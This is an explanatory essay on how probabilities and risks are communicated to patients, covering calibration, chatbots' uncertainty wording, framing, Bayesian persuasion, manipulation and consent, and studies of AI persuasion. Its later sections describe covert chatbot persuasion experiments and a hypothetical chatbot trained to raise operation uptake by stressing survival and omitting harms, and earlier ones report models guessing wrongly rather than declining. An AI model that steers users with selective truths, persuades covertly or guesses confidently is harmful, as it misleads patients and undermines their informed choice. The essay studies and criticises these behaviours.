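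Ten patients are far too few to test whether a model's probabilities are accurate. If five patients each have a true risk of 20%, the chance that exactly one will have the complication is only 41%, so even a perfect model would usually look slightly wrong. To check a 20% forecast to within about five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 250 patients who received that forecast.

### One patient, several true probabilities

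A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for some of the people who rely on it. Suppose it estimates a 20% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients having an operation, and 200 of them have the complication. It occurs in 120 of the 800 fit patients (15%) and 80 of the 200 frail patients (40%). A frail patient who would accept the operation only if the risk were below 30% will consent after being told 20%, but would have refused if told 40%.

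An audit could easily miss this. Replacing the single figure with 15% for fit patients and 40% for frail ones improves the Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.15, because most patients' figures hardly change. To find the problem, the auditor has to check calibration separately for frail patients, which requires someone to have thought of doing so.

A reference class is the group of similar cases used to estimate a probability for one person, and every patient belongs to many of them. The frail patient is one of the 1,000 and also one of the 200, and may be one of ten frail patients with diabetes, six of whom had the complication. A doctor could therefore truthfully tell this patient that the risk for people like them is 20%, 40% or 60%.

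A narrower class usually gives a better estimate because it uses more of what the doctor knows about the patient, but it contains fewer cases. With six complications in ten patients, the true risk for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The narrowest class contains only this patient, who has not had the operation yet, so it has no outcomes to count. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class with enough cases for a stable estimate, but competent doctors can disagree about how many are enough.

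### Where a chatbot's number comes from

If a chatbot tells a patient that the risk is 20%, it may have run a validated risk calculator. The figure is then as reliable as the calculator has proved in tests, provided that the chatbot entered the right facts and the patient resembles the people on whom researchers tested it. Or the chatbot may have found the figure in a published study, in which case its reliability depends on how good the study is and how closely the participants resemble the patient. Or the chatbot may have guessed. The patient sees the same "20%" in all three cases unless the chatbot names its source.

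An AI system's probability estimates can be consistent without being accurate. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated how likely learners were to get individual steps of a task right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it received more context. They barely correlated with which steps learners got right (0.03 and 0.10). Yet when the researchers repeated the questions, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at about 0.77. A patient who gets the same figure from a chatbot twice has therefore learned very little about whether it is accurate.

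Researchers can also get a probability from inside the model. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so they could ask it whether a patient has sepsis and read off the probability of "yes". The subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) is "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test result. A model may give "yes" a high probability because similar texts usually continue that way, regardless of how common the disease is among similar patients.

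### Turning numbers into words

A hospital might use a validated model to calculate a probability and a chatbot only to explain it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine language models in this role. They simulated a prediction model's output as lists of 100 probabilities, drawn from distributions with known centre and spread. For each list, the language model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The settings ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations.

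The researchers measured consistency by how often a model chose the same phrase when they repeated a question. They also measured whether a model's phrases keep the right order, so that it doesn't call one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely". They call this calibration, though it doesn't measure agreement with outcomes. It appears as the ordering score in this table, which gives results for five of the nine models. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

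| | Ordering, likelihood | Ordering, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

Most of the models were consistent but poor at ordering, and all but one did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Telling the models the centre and spread directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than reading the data.

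The poor results for likelihood come mostly from small models. Six of the nine models were open models with four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than those used in popular chatbots. GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model in the test, and it is no longer OpenAI's newest. The likelihood phrases it chose also closely matched published expert definitions.

The uncertainty scores are harder to interpret because the researchers lowered a model's score if the model left some phrases unused. A model that used three of the seven phrases in perfect order would score only 0.56. But even the widest distributions in the test had nearly all their values within about 14 percentage points of the centre, so "completely uncertain" may not have suited any of them. When the researchers measured uncertainty by each distribution's variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

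However, an estimate of 25% in this test could come with a range of roughly 15–39% or 22–28%, and the models tended to describe both as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Only the wider range includes 20%, so a patient whose decision would change at 20% would want to know which range applied.

### Turning words into numbers

Patients may also ask a chatbot what a doctor or leaflet meant by "rare". Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, put such questions to four chatbots in March 2025, varying the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. The odds of an answer without a number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe, and 4.63 times as high when the wording was anxious. For Claude, anxious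 wording raised the share of such answers from about 19% to 43%. Answers to anxiously worded questions were also 69% longer.

When the researchers told the chatbots to give a number, the answers were closer to ordinary usage than to the European Commission's definitions. This table shows the averages for questions about mild conditions, asked without anxious wording.

| | Official meaning | People's average estimate | Chatbots' average |
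|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 12% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 36% |

If "rare" came from a medicine leaflet, the chatbots' estimate of 4.2% is at least 40 times too high. A doctor speaking casually may not be using the official definition, so asking the doctor would be better than asking a chatbot.

The problem persists in newer models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, to assign probabilities to 11 uncertainty expressions without any medical context. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them slightly higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The average for people is misleading because many take "possible" to mean close to zero and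 many others take it to mean about 50%.

### Hedges and internal confidence

A chatbot's hedges would still be useful if it used them in its own way, as long as it was consistent. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that were 60% likely to be right, for instance, users could learn this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this figure for each hedge, such as "I think".

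Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 8 to 16 percentage points. With a different set of questions, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. The same "I think" can therefore reflect different levels of confidence in answers to a history question and a medical one. The ranking of each model's hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out sentences without a hedge lowered the average correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27.

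Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of its confidence, and a worse measure of its accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Even uncertainty words that perfectly matched a model's internal confidence would mislead users if that confidence were too high.

Another problem is that users usually see only the text, not the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared that confidence with people's judgments of the text. It measured internal confidence using the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o assigned to possible answers or to an answer being true. Participants read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher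 for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for it only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also overestimated how often the answers to multiple-choice questions were right. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had little confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, and participants had no reason to expect such hard questions. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling them apart.

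The experiment shows that a model can contain useful information about an answer's reliability that never reaches the user. The models tested are old, and newer ones contain much more knowledge, but that alone does not solve this problem.

### Guesses and forecasts in late 2026

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields including health and law, measures this with a "hallucination rate", the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of those it answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4% at medium effort.

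Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, but it is not the model most reluctant to guess. It answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. Leaving aside that 9%, a user would have been right to believe about 87% of its answers. If it had still answered 79% correctly but given wrong answers to only 4% of the remaining questions, that figure would be about 99%.

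A low rate is not enough either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Users need a model that answers many questions correctly and declines the rest.

Forecasting is a more direct test of stated probabilities, and AI systems have quickly improved at it. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In summer 2026, they trailed by 0.26 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports this gap as statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the top ten's result does not represent a typical bot.

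ForecastBench, another comparison, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to Metaculus, where people and bots forecast the same events at the same time.

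The results are weaker evidence about the accuracy of a probability a patient might get from a chatbot. One of the leading systems on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, whereas a chatbot may give a single unaided guess. The questions also differ from a patient's. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives examples such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a subject with plenty of public data and news coverage.

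For some questions, forecasters can copy an existing forecast. *The copier line* finds that on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beat it. There is no market price to copy for an individual patient's risk of a complication. AI systems may forecast such risks well too, but this has to be tested separately against patients' outcomes.

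Accurate forecasts also influence choices. Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether her father should move to a care home, and it correctly estimates that he has a 30% chance of a serious fall within a year if he stays at home. If that is more risk than she will accept, she has good reason to change her mind about keeping him there. But she might have decided differently if she had also asked how likely he was to be lonely in the care home. As the chatbot's forecasts become more reliable, her decision depends more on which outcomes it forecasts.

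### What "70% likely to be wrong" could mean

Someone might also ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to break a promise to a friend. An answer of "70% likely to be wrong" could mean several things, and each would need a different test.

| Possible meaning | What would test it |
|---|---|
| There is a 70% chance that the friend will be harmed in a way that makes the act wrong | What happened after many similar broken promises |
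| 70% of people would call the act wrong | A survey |
| The chatbot answers "wrong" in 70% of repeated attempts | Asking it many times |
| The act is 70% likely to be wrong even if all the facts are known | No record of outcomes |

An answer can also mix facts and moral judgment. Let h be the chance that the friend is harmed, w₁ the probability that breaking the promise is wrong if the friend is harmed, and w₀ the probability that it is wrong if the friend is not. Then

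probability that the act is wrong = h × w₁ + (1 − h) × w₀

If h is 50%, w₁ is 90% and w₀ is 50%, the result is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, or 70%. The result is also 70% if h is 10% and both w₁ and w₀ are 70%. Learning that the friend won't be harmed lowers the figure to 50% in the first case but leaves it unchanged in the second, where all the doubt is moral. Someone who hears only "70%" cannot tell whether to find out more about the friend or think harder about promises.

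Researchers could calibrate h by following up many broken promises. To calibrate w₁ or w₀ the same way, they would have to collect acts that the chatbot rated 70% likely to be wrong and count how many were wrong. That would require a moral judgment about each act, so the test would measure the chatbot's agreement with the people who judged the acts.

Mathematical conjectures, like moral questions, concern something that either is or isn't so, and a mathematician can still be 70% confident in one. A long record of such estimates can be checked for calibration because mathematicians eventually prove or refute many conjectures and agree on what counts as a proof. Moral philosophers have no comparable procedure for settling moral questions. Some of them also hold that moral judgments express attitudes and do not state facts, which makes it unclear what the 70% would be a probability of.

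If moral opinion improves over time, later agreement could serve as a partial check on moral probabilities. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, and a chatbot that gave it a low probability of being wrong would clearly be mistaken. Such cases can expose a bad set of moral probabilities, but people no longer need a probability for them. Widespread agreement is also not proof. In a society that accepted slavery, a forecaster scored against prevailing opinion would have done well by calling it permissible.

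Researchers can also test whether a chatbot's moral probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gives a 70% chance that an act is wrong and a 50% chance that the same act is permissible, at least one figure must be mistaken. The figures should also stay the same when researchers describe the act in equivalent words. Accurate probabilities must pass these tests, but passing shows little about accuracy, because a chatbot that gave 30% for wrong and 70% for permissible would pass as easily as one that gave the reverse.

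## How true numbers can steer a choice, and when that is manipulation

A chatbot with perfectly calibrated probabilities would still have to choose which ones to give a patient and how to word them. Suppose patients with a narrowed artery can have an operation or take tablets, and doctors followed 1,000 patients who had each treatment for five years.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Operation | Tablets |
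|---|---|---|
| Died within a month | 20 | 5 |
| Died within five years, including the first month | 150 | 200 |
| Had lasting nerve pain | 80 | 10 |

An adviser who favours the operation could say that 98% of patients survive the first month and that the operation cuts the risk of dying within five years by a quarter. An adviser who favours tablets could say that the operation quadruples the risk of dying within a month, that 8% of patients have lasting pain after it, and that 80% of those who take tablets are alive five years later. All of these statements are true, yet the same patient could reasonably choose the operation after hearing the first adviser and refuse it after hearing the second.

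### One set of results, two descriptions

The advisers can vary several features of the description separately.

| Feature | Favours the operation | Favours tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Survival or mortality | 98% survive the first month | 2% die in the first month |
| Relative or absolute risk | A quarter fewer deaths over five years | Five fewer deaths per 100 patients over five years |
| Time horizon | Fewer deaths after five years | Four times as many deaths in the first month |
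| Reference class, for a patient aged 78 | Five fewer deaths per 100 patients of all ages | One fewer death per 100 patients over 75 |
| Outcomes mentioned | Deaths | Deaths and lasting pain |
| Precision | Five percentage points fewer deaths | Between 1.7 and 8.3 points fewer deaths |

Only the choice between giving a survival rate and giving a mortality rate is framing in the strict sense, because anyone who hears one can work out the other. The remaining choices affect what the patient knows. For example, "a quarter fewer deaths" could mean a fall from 20% to 15% or from 0.4% to 0.3%.

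Surgery for lung cancer once offered better five-year survival than radiation but a higher risk of dying straight away. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 424 doctors and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between the two treatments. All three groups chose surgery more often when the researchers gave the chances of living than when they gave the chances of dying. *Puzzle*, a summary on a statistics website, reports that 84% of the doctors chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% did when they read that 10% die in that month.

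Framing effects are not always so large. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* cites survey research in which the choice between survival and mortality wording made little or no difference. But some clinicians interviewed for *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists* said that patients find a 10% risk of complications harder to accept than a 90% chance of avoiding them.

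Since both figures contain the same information, the wording probably works mainly by changing how much weight people give to the deaths. It can also change people's beliefs, sometimes making them more accurate. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* describes a study in which people overestimated the risk of side effects after either wording, but by less after the positive one.

Giving patients both survival and mortality figures may not lead to choices halfway between those they would make with either figure alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures or only survival were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a similar result for a more effective but more toxic treatment.

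Either adviser can use relative figures to support their case. "A quarter fewer deaths" makes a drop of five percentage points sound large, and "four times as many deaths" does the same for a rise of 1.5 points. People respond differently to relative and absolute figures, according to *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*.

The right time horizon depends on the patient. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found a strong aversion to any risk of immediate death. They combined these attitudes with survival data and concluded that radiation would be the better choice for several of the patients, even though surgery might offer better five-year survival. A doctor who gave these patients only five-year figures would have left out the risk of immediate death, which mattered most to them.

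To see how the choice of reference class matters, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group were over 75. Within five years, 35% of the older patients who had the operation died, compared with 36% of those on tablets. Among younger patients, the figures were 10% and 16%. A 78-year-old who hears that the operation prevents five deaths per 100 patients has heard a true figure that probably exaggerates the benefit at that age. But with only 200 older patients in each group, the true difference for them could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in favour of the operation to 8 points against it. An adviser who quotes "one fewer death per 100" without that range is also misleading the patient.

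Leaving out an outcome can also change a preference. In one trial in the cancer review, people chose between hormone therapy alone and a more aggressive treatment, hormone therapy with chemotherapy. Those who saw a chart of survival alone were less likely to prefer the combination than those whose chart also showed how many patients would die and from what causes. An adviser therefore cannot assume that leaving out information always makes treatment more attractive.

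False precision can hide how close a decision is, as it did with the baby's estimated weight in *Montgomery*. If the estimated reduction in five-year deaths is five percentage points, with 1,000 patients in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.3 points. A patient who would risk lasting pain only for a reduction of at least four points might accept the treatment after hearing "five points" but hesitate after hearing the range.

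### Persuading a perfectly rational patient

A clever adviser could still steer patients who ignored wording and always asked for missing facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers work for a doctor and a patient. Suppose a treatment helps 30% of patients, and a patient will accept it only if it has at least a 50% chance of helping. The adviser wants as many patients as possible to accept.

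If the adviser provides no information, everyone refuses. If a perfect test identifies the patients the treatment would help, 30% accept. The adviser can get more patients to accept by using a less accurate test that gives the result "promising" for every patient the treatment would help and for 3/7 of those it would not.

| Out of 100 patients | "Promising" | "Not promising" |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment would help | 30 | 0 |
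| Treatment would not help | 30 | 40 |

The treatment would help exactly half of the patients with a "promising" result, so all 60 accept. The adviser has reported every result truthfully, and every patient's belief is accurate.

The adviser cannot push acceptance above 60%. A rational patient's belief can rise or fall after the test, but the average belief across all patients must stay at 30%. If p is that average, t is the patients' decision threshold and a is the share who accept, the accepting patients alone contribute at least a × t to the average. Therefore

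a × t ≤ p, so a ≤ p / t = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

With a threshold of 75%, at most 40% would accept. If the treatment helped 60% of patients and the threshold were still 50%, everyone would accept without a test, and the adviser would do best to provide no information.

At a threshold of 50%, the adviser's test leaves patients no better off on average than if everyone had refused, because the 30 successes and 30 failures cancel out. A perfect test would have given them the 30 successes without the failures.

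The result depends on strong assumptions. The patient must know that the treatment helps 30% of people and how often the test gives each result, must reason correctly from these facts, and must accept when the two options are exactly equal. The adviser must know the patient's threshold, choose the test before seeing any results, and be unable to change or conceal a result afterwards. A patient who could get another test elsewhere might avoid being steered. A patient who didn't know the rule might take "promising" to mean "very likely to work" and accept because of that false belief. Software that applies one fixed rule to everyone fits the model better than a doctor who decides case by case, but only if its users know the rule.

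### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts, which lead to different conclusions about the artery operation. Suppose an adviser wants the patient to have the operation. The adviser might say "98% survive" because more patients accept after hearing that than after hearing "2% die". The adviser might leave out the lasting pain. Or the adviser might use a test like the one in the persuasion model and explain exactly how the test works.

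On one account, manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. None of these tactics does that, because the patient thinks about the information and then decides. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Saying "survive" instead of "die" would then be manipulative, but so would a graphic warning about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. The omission would not count even on the looser version, because a patient can reason well from incomplete facts.

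Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Under this definition, the adviser's wording and omission both count as manipulation, because patients seldom know what else the adviser could have said. A test whose rule the adviser has explained doesn't count. Critics object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are easy to notice.

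Robert Noggle and others treat manipulation as a kind of trickery that makes a person's beliefs, emotions or attention go wrong. A patient who hears nothing about lasting pain may well assume that there is none, so on this view the omission is manipulative. Citing the survival figure is manipulative if it makes the patient overlook the early deaths, but not if it corrects an exaggerated fear. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether the patient's reasoning must actually be faulty or the adviser must only think it is. The difference matters when a surgeon sincerely overrates an operation.

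Michael Klenk argues instead that manipulators don't care whether their method of influence shows people good reasons for what they are to do, so whether a sentence is manipulative depends on the adviser's attitude. A surgeon who says "98% survive" only to fill the operating list is manipulating patients, while one who says it because patients understand it best is not. The adviser in the persuasion model is probably manipulative too, since that adviser gives patients a genuine reason only because nothing else would work on them.

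| Account | "98% survive", chosen to raise acceptance | Leaving out the pain | The test with an explained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the looser version | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty reasoning | If it distorts the patient's beliefs or attention | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | If the adviser cares only about acceptance | On the same condition | Probably |

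Klenk's account is also the easiest to apply to AI systems. If a company trained a chatbot to increase the number of patients who accept an operation, the chatbot might learn to emphasize survival figures and leave out the pain without anyone planning it. It would be hard to show that anyone intended to trick the patient, but much easier to show that the company had not checked whether the chatbot's answers gave patients good reasons.

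An adviser can also leave out facts for the patient's own good. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes persuaders who sincerely believe their conclusion and give true reasons for it, but deliberately withhold a fact they fear would mislead the other person. He calls this rational manipulation, provided the other person has no compelling reason to expect it. People expect such omissions from salespeople but not from their doctors. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician came close to this when she kept quiet about the risk of the baby's shoulder getting stuck.

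Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong because the other person has not agreed to it and would want to judge the withheld evidence for themselves. He doesn't count merely emphasising the strongest points as manipulation, and he accepts that lack of time can excuse an omission in a short conversation. He is most concerned about cases where the persuader's role is unclear. A hospital's chatbot could be such a case if patients take it for an impartial adviser while the hospital earns more from operations than from tablets.

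### Whether a framed choice is valid consent

Suppose a patient accepts an operation after hearing "98% survive" but would have refused after hearing "2% die". The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that this consent is invalid. He adds that, since every description frames the risk in some way, consent may matter less than ethicists usually think.

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang argues that framing can invalidate consent in medicine but usually not elsewhere. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of injury, or because an advertisement said that 90% of riders were satisfied rather than that 10% were dissatisfied. Medical consent has to meet a higher standard because more is at stake and patients can't easily check the facts. Chwang argues that if ignorance makes a patient's consent invalid, then so does a preference that depends on the wording, because both make the choice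 less autonomous. But doctors can remove ignorance, and he thinks they can also remove framing effects. They could explain the effect to patients, or ask them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option, which eliminated the effect in one study.

Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, replies that equivalent figures don't deceive anyone. A furniture seller who truthfully says that 90% of couches last more than five years has no duty to explain why he didn't mention the other 10%. Director doubts that doctors can remove framing effects. If every wording manipulates the patient to the same degree, he argues, manipulation is no reason to prefer one wording over another, so the doctor should choose the one that steers patients towards the treatment that best achieves what they want.

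This goes too far, because doctors can instead choose the wording patients understand best, regardless of how many accept. They also often don't know what a patient wants until the patient has considered the facts, so a doctor who steers towards the patient's goals may be guessing what those goals are.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, argues against Hanna that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not in itself invalidate consent. One reason to agree is that the options may be nearly equal for a patient who reverses, as they were for the judge whose estimate was close to the threshold. A patient who hesitates under both wordings loses little by their own standards, whichever way they decide. A reversal is more worrying if the patient firmly accepts under one wording and firmly refuses under the other, because then neither answer reliably shows what the patient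 wants. A doctor could check for this by describing the operation again using the other wording before the patient signs, although some patients would repeat their answer just to be consistent.

Responding to the wording of a probability may even be rational. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) disputes the general rule that rational people must treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. A patient might sensibly take a surgeon's "98% survive" as a hint that the surgeon recommends the operation. The same inference is less safe with a chatbot, whose wording might only echo the patient's question.

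Lay people are more lenient about consent than most theorists. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found in more than two dozen scenarios that most people think someone can consent even when fraud led them to agree. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) examines one explanation for why some lies affect these judgments more than others, which is that people think a lie rules out consent if it concerns the essence of what someone agrees to, but not if it concerns a side issue. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that people were less likely to accept consent as valid if the person lacked the capacity to make an autonomous decision. Having the capacity but failing to use it did not have this effect, even when the decision was irrational.

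By these standards, a competent patient swayed by the word "survive" has given valid consent. A patient who never heard about the lasting pain may have too, if people see the pain as a side issue. But an 8% risk of lasting pain is very likely material under *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, so a doctor would have to disclose it. Sommers's findings show what people mean by consent but don't settle whether consent obtained by fraud ought to count. They also suggest that patients might not think to question whether their own consent is valid, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a hospital's advice is fair.

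### The objection that no description is neutral

Some defenders of framing argue that it cannot be manipulative because it is unavoidable. A doctor has to mention only survival, only mortality, or one before the other. Chwang points out that a pie chart doesn't avoid framing either, because a patient may pay more attention to the red part than to the blue part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Director replies that the example shows only that people should not use an unavoidable influence to do harm. That principle is little help when a surgeon and a patient disagree about whether an operation would be harmful.

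Even if no wording is free of influence, that doesn't justify leaving out the lasting pain, saying "a quarter fewer deaths" without giving the death rates of 20% and 15%, or giving a 78-year-old only the figures for patients of all ages. Some wordings can still be better than others. Researchers can test which wording leads to the most accurate estimates, and whether patients with the same values make the same choice under each. A hospital could also randomly vary which figure comes first. The order might still influence each patient, but it would no longer push them all in the same direction.

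### How far AI systems can move opinions

A surgeon advises one patient at a time, while a company that controls a popular chatbot could influence millions of people. The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people is about opinions on public policy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

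The models were also more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a person, and rate it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

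The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages. With that limit, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims. An AI system might therefore not need to lie about the artery operation, because it could make dozens of true claims that all favour one side. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not test selective truths separately. Most of the effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

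Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people who had already used their chatbot for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

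| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One reason for the small covert effect is that 40% of that group never discussed basic income with the AI, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the entire effect occurred among the other 60%, it was 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations for them, still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it had time to fade.

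The results are less reassuring about medical advice, although these experiments measured opinions on policy, not treatment choices. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas a patient who asks about an operation has already raised the subject. In a closer test, Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Patients might be harder to influence because the decision concerns their own body, or easier because they know much less about arteries than about social media.

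## What honest communication of uncertainty requires

An adviser can steer a patient using only true statements, so honest advice requires more than accuracy. Blastland and co-authors proposed five rules for experts who want to leave the decision to their audience. Experts should aim to inform, not persuade; describe benefits and harms without making weak evidence look as good as strong evidence; disclose uncertainty; state how good the evidence is; and correct misunderstandings the audience has probably encountered.

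Some experts fear that such openness would make people trust them less. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two experiments with UK adults. Participants read either a persuasive text based on official publications or a balanced version rewritten to follow the five rules. In one experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated people read about COVID-19 vaccines and trusted the two versions about equally. In the other, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant and trusted the balanced version slightly more (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale). In both experiments, people who were already sceptical trusted the balanced version more.

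In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, about a third of the 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines, and most of that third thought key information had been missing. People can misjudge what changed their minds, but the complaint is consistent with Kerr and colleagues' results for sceptics.

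However, people who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the plant more, although they trusted the text less. A company that rated its chatbot by how many users followed its advice would have a reason to prefer the persuasive version.

### Figures that a patient can compare

A patient choosing between treatments needs the absolute risk under each one. Zipkin, Umscheid and Keating (2014), in *Evidence-based risk communication*, reviewed research on how to present risks and concluded that absolute risks and visual aids can improve understanding, but that the "number needed to treat", the number of people who must have a treatment for one of them to benefit, can reduce it. If an operation lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%, this number is 1 / (0.20 − 0.15) = 20. In one study described in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*,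 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial, regardless of the number needed to treat they were shown.

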